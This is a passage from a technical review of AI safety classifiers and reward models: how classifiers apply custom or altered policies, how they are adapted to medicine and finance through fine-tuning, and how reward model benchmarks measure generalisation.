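| Unsafe → safe | 73.8% | 76.4% | 68.0% | 72.2% |
| Safe → unsafe | 38.0% | 40.6% | 54.2% | 57.0% |
| Average | 64.7% | 67.1% | 72.0% | 74.2% |

With full reasoning, SingGuard catches 66% of the items that are unsafe under the altered policy, compared with 45% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Its false positive rate is slightly higher, at 18% against 16%. The improvement comes entirely from catching more violations. When the altered policy permits something that the default taxonomy forbids, SingGuard is slightly less accurate than either general-purpose model. It also misses 43% of the items that only a new rule makes unsafe. Results may be worse on policies that people write for their own use, because the developers created the test with methods similar to those used to create the training data.

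### How much does policy variety matter?

Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, instead trained on 40,000 policies. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined these into the policies. Language models then wrote a conversation for each policy. GPT-4o labelled the conversations one rule at a time, since judging a single rule is easier than judging a whole policy.

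The resulting dataset, DynaBench, also has a test set of 543 carefully written examples, whose rules do not appear in the training data. The rules range from regulatory requirements to bans on offering discounts. Hoover and colleagues trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on different data mixtures. The safety-only mixture came from four public datasets, with simple policies written to match their labels.

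| Training data | F1 on WildGuard | F1 on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Public safety datasets only | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| DynaBench only | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Half of each | 77.2 | 66.7 |
| Half of each, with twice as many fine-tuning examples | 74.5 | 71.8 |

Without the varied policies, training on safety data nearly doubled F1 on ordinary harms but added less than 7 points on DynaBench. Reasoning does not explain the difference, because the model scored 75.9 when Hoover and colleagues trained it on DynaBench labels alone, with no written reasoning. Reasoning did raise F1 from 53.2 to 68.0 on WildGuard, whose harm categories are absent from DynaBench.

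The finished DynaGuard 8B scored 73.1 on DynaBench, compared with 70.1 for GPT-4o-mini and 13.1 for Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 3's score is so low partly because many of DynaBench's rules have nothing to do with safety.

The evidence for Roblox Guard 1.0, a classifier from the games platform Roblox, is weaker than it first appears. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports training it on 384,233 examples, about 45% of them synthetic. Without the synthetic examples, its F1 on the researchers' own benchmark fell from 79.6 to 20.3.

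Nandwana and colleagues generated the synthetic examples from the same Roblox policy that the benchmark uses. The 59-point drop therefore shows the value of training on examples of the rules in question, which is much closer to retraining than to replacing it. OpenAI's moderation dataset is a better test of their claim that the classifier generalises to unseen taxonomies. The synthetic data raised F1 there from 49.2 to 70.3, but Llama Guard 3 scored 79.4.

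GPT-4o scored 66.3 on the Roblox benchmark without any of this training, so a capable general-purpose model may be able to do much of what a specially trained classifier does, at least when the rules are as easy to understand as "do not ask for donations".

### Deleting the broken rule

High scores on varied policies still don't prove that a classifier depends on the right rule. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this by taking an unsafe example, deleting every rule that it broke and leaving the rest of the policy unchanged. The correct label then becomes "safe", so a classifier that follows the policy should change its verdict.

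Suppose a clinic's assistant tells a user that her 81-year-old mother can take 500 mg of paracetamol every six hours. The clinic's policy has three rules: do not recommend a dose for a particular person, do not reveal patient records, and do not ask for card details.

| Policy | Correct verdict | Verdict of a classifier that ignores the rules |
|---|---|---|
| All three rules | Unsafe, dosage rule | Unsafe |
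| Same rules in another order | Unsafe, dosage rule | Unsafe |
| Dosage rule deleted | Safe | Unsafe |

Only the last row shows the problem. If the policy also had a general ban on medical advice, the tester would have to delete that rule too, because the reply would still break it.

Li and colleagues ran the test on three models. After the deletion, Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, its thinking version, which writes out its reasoning first, in 82%, and DynaGuard 8B in only 36%. When the researchers removed the entire policy, all three models labelled almost everything safe. DynaGuard evidently responds to the presence of a policy, but much less to which rules it contains.

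The 64% for plain Qwen3-4B should be read with some caution, because a model that rarely flags anything will usually return "safe" after a deletion whether or not it used the rules. Its accuracy and F1 imply that it correctly flagged only about 7% of all test items, compared with 21% for the thinking version and 18% for DynaGuard 8B.

DynaGuard's training data may explain its poor result. The policies vary widely, but Hoover and colleagues generated each conversation to fit its own policy. An assistant giving in to a pushy customer, for example, can look like a violation even without the rule. SingGuard addresses this weakness more directly by keeping the text and changing the rule.

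Li and colleagues also altered DynaBench. In 30% of the unsafe examples, they deleted every rule that had been violated and changed the correct label to "safe". They also shuffled the rules in half of all the examples. The table includes their own classifier (LPG) and GuardReasoner, an older classifier that reasons in writing. A dash means they give no figure.

| Model | Switched to "safe" after deletion | Accuracy, original DynaBench | Accuracy, altered DynaBench | F1, altered DynaBench |
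|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 56.9% | 63.1% | 26.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 82% | 67.4% | 65.0% | 55.1 |
| DynaGuard 4B | – | 71.8% | 59.5% | 53.2 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 36% | – | 71.8% | 56.6 |
| GuardReasoner 3B | – | 58.6% | 58.7% | 31.3 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | – | – | 57.7% | 27.8 |
| LPG 4B | – | 73.9% | 72.2% | 58.8 |

DynaGuard 4B lost 12 points of accuracy when the policies changed, while LPG lost less than 2. Plain Qwen3-4B gained 6 points, probably because it labels most items safe and the changes made more items safe.

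LPG's small loss is encouraging but does not show that LPG passes the deletion test. If half of the original examples were unsafe, the deletions would affect only 15% of the items, so a classifier could ignore every deletion and still reach 85% accuracy. Every unsafe example in LPG's training data also included the rule it broke, so LPG never learned from deletions. A separate deletion result for LPG would be much more informative than its overall accuracy.

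GPT-4o, a larger general-purpose model, did better than LPG on policies that were not in LPG's training data. On a benchmark of rules for AI agents that use websites, GPT-4o had an F1 of 87.8, compared with 77.9 for LPG and 77.0 for DynaGuard 4B.

### Instructions or examples?

A developer can also convey a policy without retraining by putting examples of past decisions in the prompt. Majumdar and colleagues compared this with about 3,000 words of written instructions, which contained definitions, principles and detailed rules. The examples were ten moderated posts for each of Bluesky's labels and ten safe posts. The table gives F1 on the 1,000 random posts when the examples were the most typical posts for each label.

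| Model | Written instructions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22. Human reviewers judged only 2.7% of these posts unsafe, or about 27, so detecting one more unsafe post changes recall by about four percentage points. The gap between 0.60 and 0.59 is therefore too small to be meaningful, and even the larger gap for Gemma could be due to chance.

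Speed and price differ more clearly. Examples made Gemma about 6.5 times slower and Gemini 2.7 times as expensive, because the models had to process all the example posts, including their images, with every new post. Choosing the examples was also difficult, because past posts similar to the one under review made the models flag too many posts.

The detailed rules and exceptions mattered most in the written instructions. Models given only the names and definitions of the labels flagged far more posts than the human reviewers did, and adding the rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags. A hospital that writes only "no medical advice" should therefore expect many false alarms. It would do better to explain whether the rule covers reading out a leaflet or repeating a doctor's instructions.

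Majumdar and colleagues also tested Shieldstral, a classifier that its developers trained to accept different policies. Given Bluesky's full policy, it flagged 34% of the random posts and had an F1 of 0.13, compared with 0.35 for the general-purpose Mistral model it came from. Training for custom policies evidently doesn't guarantee good results on a new platform's policy.

### Delay and computing cost

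Written reasoning is the main source of delay. SingGuard takes 7.28 seconds per item with full reasoning and 0.43 seconds without. In hybrid mode, it gives an immediate verdict when its confidence is high and writes out its reasoning otherwise. This mode averages 0.67 seconds per item, and its accuracy on altered policies, 73.8%, is almost the same as with full reasoning.

LPG replaces written reasoning with ten internal steps that produce no text. It averages 0.75 seconds per item, compared with 8.4 seconds for the thinking version of Qwen3-4B on the same hardware. DynaGuard 4B is faster, at 0.23 seconds, because it gives its verdict directly.

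Reasoning is not always worth the delay. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) tested Nvidia's 4-billion-parameter classifier on nine sets of custom policies. The table gives F1 for each set. The first four come from the DynaGuardrail benchmark and the other five from CoSA, a set of policies for particular roles.

| Policy | Nemotron, no reasoning | Nemotron, reasoning | Granite Guardian 3.3 |
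|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Finance | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Tax | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Prompt injection | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Game | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Public prosecutor | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Book publisher | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Language learning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

Reasoning raised F1 by 11 points on the game policy and lowered it by 13 on the film policy, and average F1 was 0.85 with or without it. Without reasoning, Nemotron took about 33 milliseconds per item on DynaGuardrail. A developer could reasonably leave reasoning off by default and turn it on for policies where it improves results in testing.

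The scores for finance and tax suggest that a small classifier can apply written rules in a specialised field. However, Singh and colleagues included financial and healthcare policies in the training data, so the result doesn't show how well Nemotron would do in a field it wasn't trained on.

Large services also have to consider how much of their computing power goes to safety reasoning. OpenAI reports that the share was as high as 16% in some of its recent launches. To limit this use in areas such as biology and self-harm, it first runs small, fast classifiers with high recall and sends only the content they flag to Safety Reasoner.

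This arrangement partly brings back the need for retraining. If a clinic adds a rule about dosage but its first classifier does not recognise dosage questions, the reasoning model will never receive them, however well the clinic writes the rule.

### Sensitivity to order and wording

Changing the order of the rules in a policy often changes a model's verdicts, although it should not. Li and colleagues presented the same rules in three orders on GuardSet-X, the dataset from Kang and colleagues' study. DynaGuard 8B gave consistent verdicts on 87% of the items, and its accuracy fell from 81.7% with the original order to 74.2% on average with the others. The thinking version of Qwen3-4B was consistent on 89% of items and lost no accuracy. A developer can easily check for this problem by shuffling the rules and comparing the verdicts.

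Wording causes a different problem, because two models can interpret the same seemingly clear rule differently. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 usually agreed when they applied Bluesky's policy, but Gemma labelled some posts "rude" that Qwen considered safe. Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen more often cited the exceptions. When two members of Majumdar's team reviewed the disagreements, they often differed on which model was right. More training would not resolve such cases, because the policy doesn't settle them.

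A classifier's written reasoning can help a developer find ambiguous rules, but it isn't a reliable record of how the classifier applied the policy. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning may contain invented content, including language that doesn't match the policy the model received.

### Rules that presuppose expert knowledge

A policy can define what is forbidden, but it contains only the facts its author included. A classifier can apply the rule "Do not recommend a dose for a particular person" with little more than careful reading. To apply "Do not recommend drugs that interact dangerously", it also needs information about which drugs those are, such as ibuprofen and warfarin, and stronger wording won't supply that information.

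The author could add that pair of drugs to the policy, which is sensible when the list is short. But a full list of interactions would be very long, and long policies are harder to apply. Hoover and colleagues found that Qwen3's accuracy on DynaBench fell as policies grew from one rule to more than 40.

Some rules, such as a ban on unsuitable investments, also depend on facts about the client that the conversation may not contain. If the information is available but the classifier lacks the expertise to use it, the developer needs to either use a model that already has that expertise or fine-tune the classifier on expert-labelled examples.

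## When does a safety classifier need training on examples from the domain?

A safety classifier needs training on domain examples when it has a clear policy and all the relevant facts but still gives safe and unsafe items similar scores. Recent studies report large gains from such training in medicine and finance, in one case with only 640 labelled examples. But most test on data produced in the same way as the training data, and few check whether the classifier got worse elsewhere.

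*Llama Guard* (2023) tested Meta's first Llama Guard classifier by fine-tuning it on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the training data from ToxicChat, which defines harm differently from Meta. With 20% of the data, Llama Guard did about as well as Llama 2 7B, the language model it was built on, did with all of it. Earlier safety training therefore reduced the number of new labels needed by about four fifths. In *GradSafe* (2024), a logistic regression on features computed from a language model also needed only 20% of the ToxicChat data to match a Llama Guard fine-tuned on all of it.

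### Five ways to adapt a classifier

The table lists the main options, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Method | What the developer needs | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | A labelled sample from the new field | Scores that are too high or too low across the board |
| Add examples to the prompt | A few past decisions, and more computing per message | Unfamiliar wording, or a definition that is easier to show than to write |
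| Train a small add-on | Hundreds or thousands of labelled examples | New wording, formats and definitions, and some expert knowledge |
| Fine-tune the whole model | Similar data and more memory | The same shifts, with more freedom to change the model |
| Build a new classifier | Large datasets and expert help | Missing skills, such as checking a dose calculation |

Moving the threshold works only if unsafe items already tend to score higher than safe ones. Suppose two clinics each receive 100 unsafe and 900 safe messages, and both lower the threshold because their classifiers miss too many of the unsafe ones.

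| Threshold | Clinic A: recall, false positive rate, precision | Clinic B: recall, false positive rate, precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30%, 1%, 77% | 30%, 30%, 10% |
| 0.2 | 80%, 5%, 64% | 80%, 80%, 10% |

Clinic A's classifier ranks the messages well but scores them too low, so the new threshold solves most of the problem. At clinic B, safe and unsafe messages have the same distribution of scores, so any threshold flags the same share of each. Precision therefore stays at 10%, the share of all messages that are unsafe.

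Sometimes a classifier gives a safe case and an unsafe one the same score because its input is the same for both. *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 400 mg of ibuprofen, which is fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone who takes warfarin or has impaired kidneys. A classifier that reads only the prescription can't tell these patients apart, and training it on more prescriptions won't help. The developer first has to add the patient's details to the input.

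*Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (2025) describes one method that puts the same five example messages in every prompt and another that retrieves examples for each message. A handful of examples can show a model where a boundary lies, but they can't teach it a specialised subject such as pharmacology.

The usual small add-on is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), and adds a multiple of their product BA to W. If d and k are 4,096 and r is 16, B and A together contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W.

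### Before and after training on prescriptions

Khosravi and colleagues used LoRA to train several guard models to judge whether a prescription is safe for a particular patient. Each patient profile has 20 attributes, such as kidney function, allergies and current medication. Anthropic's Claude wrote the 5,001 cases from drug reference works, and medical students reviewed 507 of them. About half the safe cases look risky, which makes them useful for measuring false alarms.

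The training set had 3,769 cases covering 65 drugs, and the test set had 729 cases covering 11 other drugs. For each training case, a language model also wrote an explanation linking the risks to the patient's details.

| Guard | Accuracy, before → after | Recall, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 78.2% → 87.0% | 70.7% → 96.3% | 13.7% → 23.1% |
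| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.6% → 90.0% | 86.5% → 96.3% | 28.0% → 16.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 67.4% → 91.2% | 93.4% → 96.8% | 60.9% → 14.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 8B | 60.1% → 89.7% | 97.4% → 96.3% | 80.3% → 17.4% |
| WildGuard 7B | 46.8% → 91.5% | 0.5% → 87.1% | 0.0% → 3.7% |

Accuracy improved for every guard, but Qwen3Guard 4B also began to flag nearly a quarter of safe prescriptions. Khosravi and colleagues reduced this to 12.3%, with no loss of recall, by training the guard to write out a check of each risk before giving its verdict. They also tried reinforcement learning as an alternative, which raised ShieldGemma 2B's recall from 95.3% to 98.4% but increased its false positive rate from 15.4% to 40.1%.

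Models trained in the same way but without the patient's details were 12 to 20 points less accurate. Earlier safety training gave Qwen3Guard 4B no advantage over the general-purpose Qwen3 4B, which reached 87.4% after the same training. This differs from Llama Guard's results on ToxicChat, probably because checking a prescription has little in common with recognising abuse or violence.

Testing on new drugs is harder than testing on a random split, but the same process generated all the cases. On records from real patients and drug databases, the trained guards found most of the known hazards, but only 27% to 41% of the risk categories they flagged were correct. Khosravi and colleagues suggest that the guards learned to treat a detailed patient record as a sign of danger, because the synthetic profiles were simpler than real ones. The labels for the real records came from rules and are noisy,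 so the true precision may be higher. The main results don't include general safety benchmarks, which would be needed to show whether the guards still detect ordinary harm.

### Before and after training on financial rules

Dou and colleagues measured performance on general benchmarks. They trained FinGuard from the general-purpose model Qwen3 8B, first with LoRA on 495,590 synthetic examples and then with reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote questions with an intended label and tried to classify them. It earned the highest reward for questions it classified correctly about half the time, so the training concentrated on difficult cases.

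| F1 | Qwen3 8B | FinGuard | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial prompts | 16.7 | 90.2 | 35.5 |
| Financial responses | 22.9 | 85.4 | 73.5 |
| General prompts | 79.2 | 81.0 | 86.8 |
| General responses | 79.6 | 82.4 | 85.9 |

Most of the improvement on financial prompts came from the labelled examples, which raised F1 to 84.1 before the reinforcement learning. FinGuard did not lose general accuracy, but it started from a model that was not a dedicated guard. A bank that replaced Qwen3Guard with FinGuard would lose about 6 points on general prompts and 3.5 on general responses. It could avoid this by running both, but that would take more computing and probably produce more false alarms.

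FinGuard probably scores higher on the financial test than it would in a bank. Experts corrected the test labels, but the questions came from the same process as the training data. That process produced several variants of each question, and variants of the same question may have ended up in both the training and test sets.

A separate test used policies from ten new documents. Dou and colleagues trained FinGuard further on questions it generated from those policies, without any human labels, and F1 rose from 68.4 to 93.6. All 100 test questions were unsafe, so these scores mean FinGuard caught 52 before the extra training and 88 after it. A classifier that flagged everything would have scored 100, so the test can't show whether the extra training taught FinGuard the new policies or only made it flag more questions about consumer rights.

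### UniGuard and changes of format

*UniGuard* addresses the problem that a guard trained on prompts and responses may miss the same harm when it appears in an AI agent's log. For example, a privacy leak could be a sentence in a reply, or it could happen because one agent in a group ignores another's privacy warning.

UniGuard's developers started with 1,000 cases from four public safety datasets. They kept the original prompts and responses, and had a language model turn each case into longer conversations, logs of single agents and logs of several agents working together. This produced 8,482 texts, about 6,000 of them agent logs, with safe and unsafe versions. The developers then fine-tuned all the weights of the smallest Qwen3Guard, which has 0.6 billion parameters, with three objectives:

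- **Classification** trains the guard to label each text correctly.
- **Contrastive learning** makes the guard's internal representations similar for texts that come from the same case and have the same label, and pushes other texts apart.
- **Calibration** compares the guard's confidence in its verdict, c, with the average probability r that it gives the correct label on other versions of the same case. The penalty is 0.2 × max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, r − c − 0.05)².

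If c is 0.95 and r is 0.60, the calibration penalty is 0.018. With the values swapped, it is 0.009, so the guard's penalty is twice as large for overconfidence as for underconfidence.

The developers tested UniGuard on agent logs (ATBench), agent logs with a written policy (PolicyGuardBench) and conversations with a written policy (DynaBench). The table gives F1 scores. "Ordinary fine-tuning" uses the same data as UniGuard but omits the contrastive and calibration objectives.

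| Model | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, before training | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 |
| UniGuard | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| UniGuard with added policies | 66.5 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| PolicyGuard 4B | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |

UniGuard gains 45 points on average, 32 of which come from ordinary fine-tuning on the new formats. The larger 4B and 8B versions scored within about a point of the small one on every benchmark.

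F1 makes the gain on agent logs hard to interpret. If half the items in a test are unsafe, a classifier that flags everything gets an F1 of 67, about the same as UniGuard on ATBench. UniGuard has probably learned more than to flag everything, because its F1 rises to 75 on the 73% of ATBench items where its confidence is highest. But some of the jump from 9.8 may come from the guard flagging many items where it used to flag almost none.

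Training a guard on one set of policies evidently does little to improve its scores on others. For the "added policies" version, the developers generated extra examples from PolicyGuardBench's training policies. This raised the score on that benchmark from 64.78 to 70.26, but the scores on ATBench and DynaBench rose by only 0.14 and 0.39 points. PolicyGuard 4B, a guard built to detect policy violations by agents, is an extreme case of the same pattern, with the best score on PolicyGuardBench and the worst on ATBench.

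UniGuard kept its accuracy on ordinary prompts and responses. Across eight tests, its F1 fell by an average of 0.35 points, and the largest drop was about 1 point. Six of the tests come from datasets that also supplied training cases, which would help prevent losses, but the changes on the other two were also small (−0.7 and +0.1).

The calibration objective also made thresholds more reliable. The developers chose a confidence threshold that let the guard classify at least 80% of development cases automatically and send the rest for review. On the three new benchmarks, UniGuard still classified 73% to 78% of cases automatically, while a version without calibration classified only 34% to 42%. A clinic could use the same method to adapt a guard to long consultations, but it would need medical cases to start from. The developers don't claim that UniGuard works in new safety domains.

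### Can training damage a guard?

Fine-tuning can overwrite what a model has already learned, which is called forgetting. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*. They used LoRA to train three guards on 2,000 ordinary instructions and answers with no harmful content. Granite Guardian 3.0 2B refused 85% of harmful prompts before the training and none afterwards. WildGuard's refusal rate fell from 35% to 5%, while Llama Guard 3's rose from 5% to 15%.

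This is weak evidence about domain training. Hossain and colleagues used only 20 harmful prompts and counted refusals by searching for keywords, although guards are meant to output labels. By this measure, the original Llama Guard 3 handled only one prompt in 20 correctly. The training data also had no safety labels, so the guards were learning a different task. The result shows that a guard can stop working if a developer trains it as a chatbot, but it doesn't show how much a guard would lose from learning to label medical conversations.

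Hossain and colleagues also tested a remedy. During training, they penalised changes in the internal activations that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, using a small set of safety prompts as a reference. With this penalty, Granite Guardian's refusal rate after training was 75% instead of zero.

A simpler precaution is to mix general safety examples into the domain data. When Hoover and colleagues did this in their DynaGuard experiments, the model recognised general harms better than one trained only on custom policies, but it applied the custom policies less well.

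### Three systems built for medicine

The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* describes MedGuard, a purpose-built classifier trained using seven teacher models. One teacher supplied overall verdicts, and the other six taught specialised skills, such as checking calculations and searching for evidence. The calculation teacher alone was trained on 18,000 examples. On its developers' own benchmark, MedGuard's mean F1 is 82.3 for the 4B version, 82.4 for the 9B and 87.4 for the 27B. On two other tests, which measure how well models detect false medical statements, the 4B version averaged 73.9% accuracy with a search tool.

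Broyde and Joshi (2026), in *Multi-Tier Edge Triage*, built a much smaller system for a fictional healthcare company. The company's assistant must not reveal patients' identities, diagnose or prescribe, use language above a fifth-grade reading level, or agree with criticism of the clinic. A Gemini model wrote 500 pairs of texts matched in length. In each pair, one text follows all four rules and the other breaks exactly one.

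Each round of cross-validation used 640 texts for training, 160 to decide when to stop training and 200 for testing. A logistic regression on top of an unchanged 335-million-parameter language model was 86.8% accurate. Fine-tuning the whole model raised accuracy to 98.9%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a general-purpose cloud model, reached 99.2% with no training examples.

Fine-tuning made the small model about as accurate as the cloud model, and it took 39 milliseconds per check compared with the cloud model's 569. The two models made different mistakes. When the small model decided the clear cases and sent the remaining 1.9% to 6.2% of texts to Gemini, the combination was 99.4% to 99.7% accurate.

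Broyde and Joshi did not test the fine-tuned classifier outside their own datasets. The 1,000 texts cover only 50 scenarios, so random splits put texts from the same scenario in both the training and test sets. They report a test that held out whole scenarios for the logistic regression, but not for the fine-tuned classifier. The logistic regression's accuracy averaged 87.0% in this test but fell to 60.0% on the worst scenario. Clinicians did not review the full dataset. Texts written by one Gemini model may also be unusually easy for another to judge.

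*CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers patients' questions and uses no domain training. A small model first classifies the question and asks about missing details, such as whether the patient is pregnant. GPT-4o-mini then writes an answer, and two copies of Llama 3.1 8B rate its clinical risk and its risk of false statements from 1 to 5. The system releases the answer only if both ratings are 2 or lower, and otherwise revises it up to three times or blocks it.

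Nasarian and colleagues tested CareGuardAI mostly on questions from outside the project, using three public benchmarks, but they graded the answers within the project. Their main result is that on MedHallu, the share of answers with both ratings at 2 or lower rose from 60% for GPT-4o-mini alone to 99.5% with CareGuardAI. But the system revises or blocks answers until they meet this same standard. In a separate test, the rater for false statements had an AUC of only 0.77, so it would have missed some errors. Clinicians did not check the answers. The average delay was 13.8 seconds, and Nasarian and colleagues acknowledge that the system may send too many low-risk questions to a doctor.

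### When the evidence favours fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is most justified when no threshold separates safe from unsafe items and a capable general model also fails with the full policy in its prompt. In Chinese financial compliance, for example, GPT-5.1 and a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model both received the financial taxonomy, but neither exceeded an F1 of 79 on prompts or 65 on responses. Fine-tuning can also make sense when a general model is accurate but too slow or expensive, as in Broyde and Joshi's system.

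A safety classifier may not need training on medical examples to catch ordinary harm expressed in medical language. Llama Guard 3 1B and ShieldGemma 2B already blocked more than 90% of the dangerous medical questions that Li and colleagues gave them. A hospital using one of them would gain more from reducing false alarms, which would require examples of legitimate questions that sound dangerous.

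The studies don't give a reliable minimum number of examples. Broyde and Joshi used 640 examples for four simple rules, Khosravi and colleagues used 3,769 for prescriptions, and Dou and colleagues used almost half a million for financial regulations. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can beat its policy-conditioned model. Label quality probably matters as much as the number of labels.

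The evidence is thinnest for law, where none of these studies compares a guard before and after training. It is also thin for real company data, because language models wrote most of the training and test cases in medicine and finance. Where researchers measured forgetting properly, the results are encouraging, but they come mainly from FinGuard, which did not start as a guard, and UniGuard, which trained on general harms. A hospital that fine-tunes an existing guard on its own cases should therefore keep the original and compare the two versions on general safety tests before switching.

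## How well do reward models carry over to new kinds of task?

A reward model trained on one kind of task can be no better than chance on another. In an experiment by Razin and colleagues, discriminative models trained on general chat ranked 75% of new chat pairs correctly but only 51% of pairs in one mathematics test. Models trained on mathematics scored about 49% on chat. The leading reward models do well in several fields, but their developers train them on data from several fields.

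### Three general benchmarks

*RewardBench* (2024) introduced the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one, and the benchmark measures how often a reward model scores the chosen answer higher (pairwise accuracy). According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024; RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), RewardBench's 2,985 prompts cover ordinary chat, deliberately misleading chat answers, safety and reasoning.

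Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) objected in *RM-Bench* that benchmark builders often take the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model. A reward model can then do well by recognising the strong model's style. In most RM-Bench pairs, GPT-4o wrote both answers, and the wrong one contains a small error. One wrong answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum entanglement, when it should say superposition. A reward model scored the correct sentence 4.48, the wrong one 4.47 and a longer version of the wrong one 4.66.

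RM-Bench tests whether a reward model scores a correct answer above a wrong one. Each answer comes in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting. In "normal" comparisons, both answers have the same style. The correct answer is more elaborate than the wrong one in "easy" comparisons and less elaborate in "hard" ones. The best model in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. On hard comparisons in mathematics and code, it scored 28.4% and 30.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

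*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by giving the reward model four answers, usually with only one correct, so chance accuracy is 25%. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished questions from real users, which reduces the risk of contamination. The benchmark has six domains: factuality, precise instructions (such as "answer without the letter u"), mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and "ties". Questions in the last domain, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, have several equally good answers.

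Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, but the new format alone could account for much of the drop, because a model must now rank the correct answer above three wrong ones instead of one. A model that is right on 89% of pairs, with independent errors, would do this 70% of the time (0.89³). One of Malik and colleagues' own models came close to that estimate, scoring 88.9 on RewardBench and 72.6 on RewardBench 2. This is only a rough check, since errors on the same prompt are unlikely to be independent, but it is a reason to treat the 20-point drop as weak evidence that reward models fail on new prompts.

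There is some evidence that developers overfitted to the first benchmark. Scores on the two benchmarks agreed less closely for other developers' models than for those Malik and colleagues trained.

Scores have since risen. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-RM*, give these figures:

| Reward model | Type | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-RM, using Qwen3.5-27B | Generative | 85.0 | 91.5 |
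| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Discriminative | 84.1 | 92.8 |
| RM-R1-32B | Generative | 71.0 | 83.9 |

Skill-RM gives a general-purpose language model a written evaluation procedure, along with marking criteria and tools such as a code checker.

Reward models have also become much better at ignoring style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists scores on the hard setting of RM-Bench of 42.1% for an older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, 54.8% for a newer one with 0.6 billion and 70.1% for a newer one with 8 billion. Much of the gain probably comes from more training data, since Skywork's original preference dataset had about 80,000 pairs and its successor has 40 million. Some could come from contamination, because RM-Bench takes its prompts from public sources.

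None of the three benchmarks has a legal or medical section, a gap that specialised tests such as *LegalRewardBench* (2026) are meant to fill.

### Why implicit reward models depend on exact wording

An implicit reward model calculates its score from two probabilities:

score = β × ln(p_model / p_reference)

Here p_model is the probability that the trained language model assigns to the answer, given the prompt. The reference is usually the same language model before this training, and β is a constant, 0.01 in Razin and colleagues' main experiments. If training doubles an answer's probability, its score is 0.01 × ln 2, or about 0.007, but the scale of the scores doesn't affect how answers are ranked.

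A language model calculates the probability of an answer one token at a time, and at each position the probabilities of all possible tokens add up to 1. If training makes "yes" more probable, other tokens, possibly including "certainly", must become less probable. An answer's score can therefore fall because the score of another answer with the same meaning rose.

A discriminative model avoids this competition because its scoring head uses the internal representation of the whole answer. Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step changes its score for a new answer, assuming that the representations stay fixed. The change is proportional to

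h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected)),

where h is the list of numbers that represents a prompt and answer, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The score rises if the new answer is more similar to the chosen answer than to the rejected one. "Yes" and "certainly" have similar representations, so training on one usually helps with the other.

For an implicit model, the same calculation involves every pair of tokens in the new and training answers. A pair's weight can be negative if the tokens differ but would fit in the same place. In a simplified case with one-token answers, Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit model is exactly 50% accurate on answers whose tokens were absent from the training data.

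They also tested this with prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They trained reward models to prefer replies such as "In my view, the answer is yes" to replies such as "My judgement: no". They then changed the wording, using "certainly" and "absolutely" for agreement and "not really" and "nope" for disagreement. The discriminative models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit models ranked almost every pair backwards (about 2% accuracy), as competition between tokens would predict.

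Razin and colleagues found evidence against another proposed explanation, that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They used a puzzle in which the correct answer is a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start, which is easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model could not produce a single correct route, yet it identified the correct one in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the discriminative model.

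### From chat to mathematics and code

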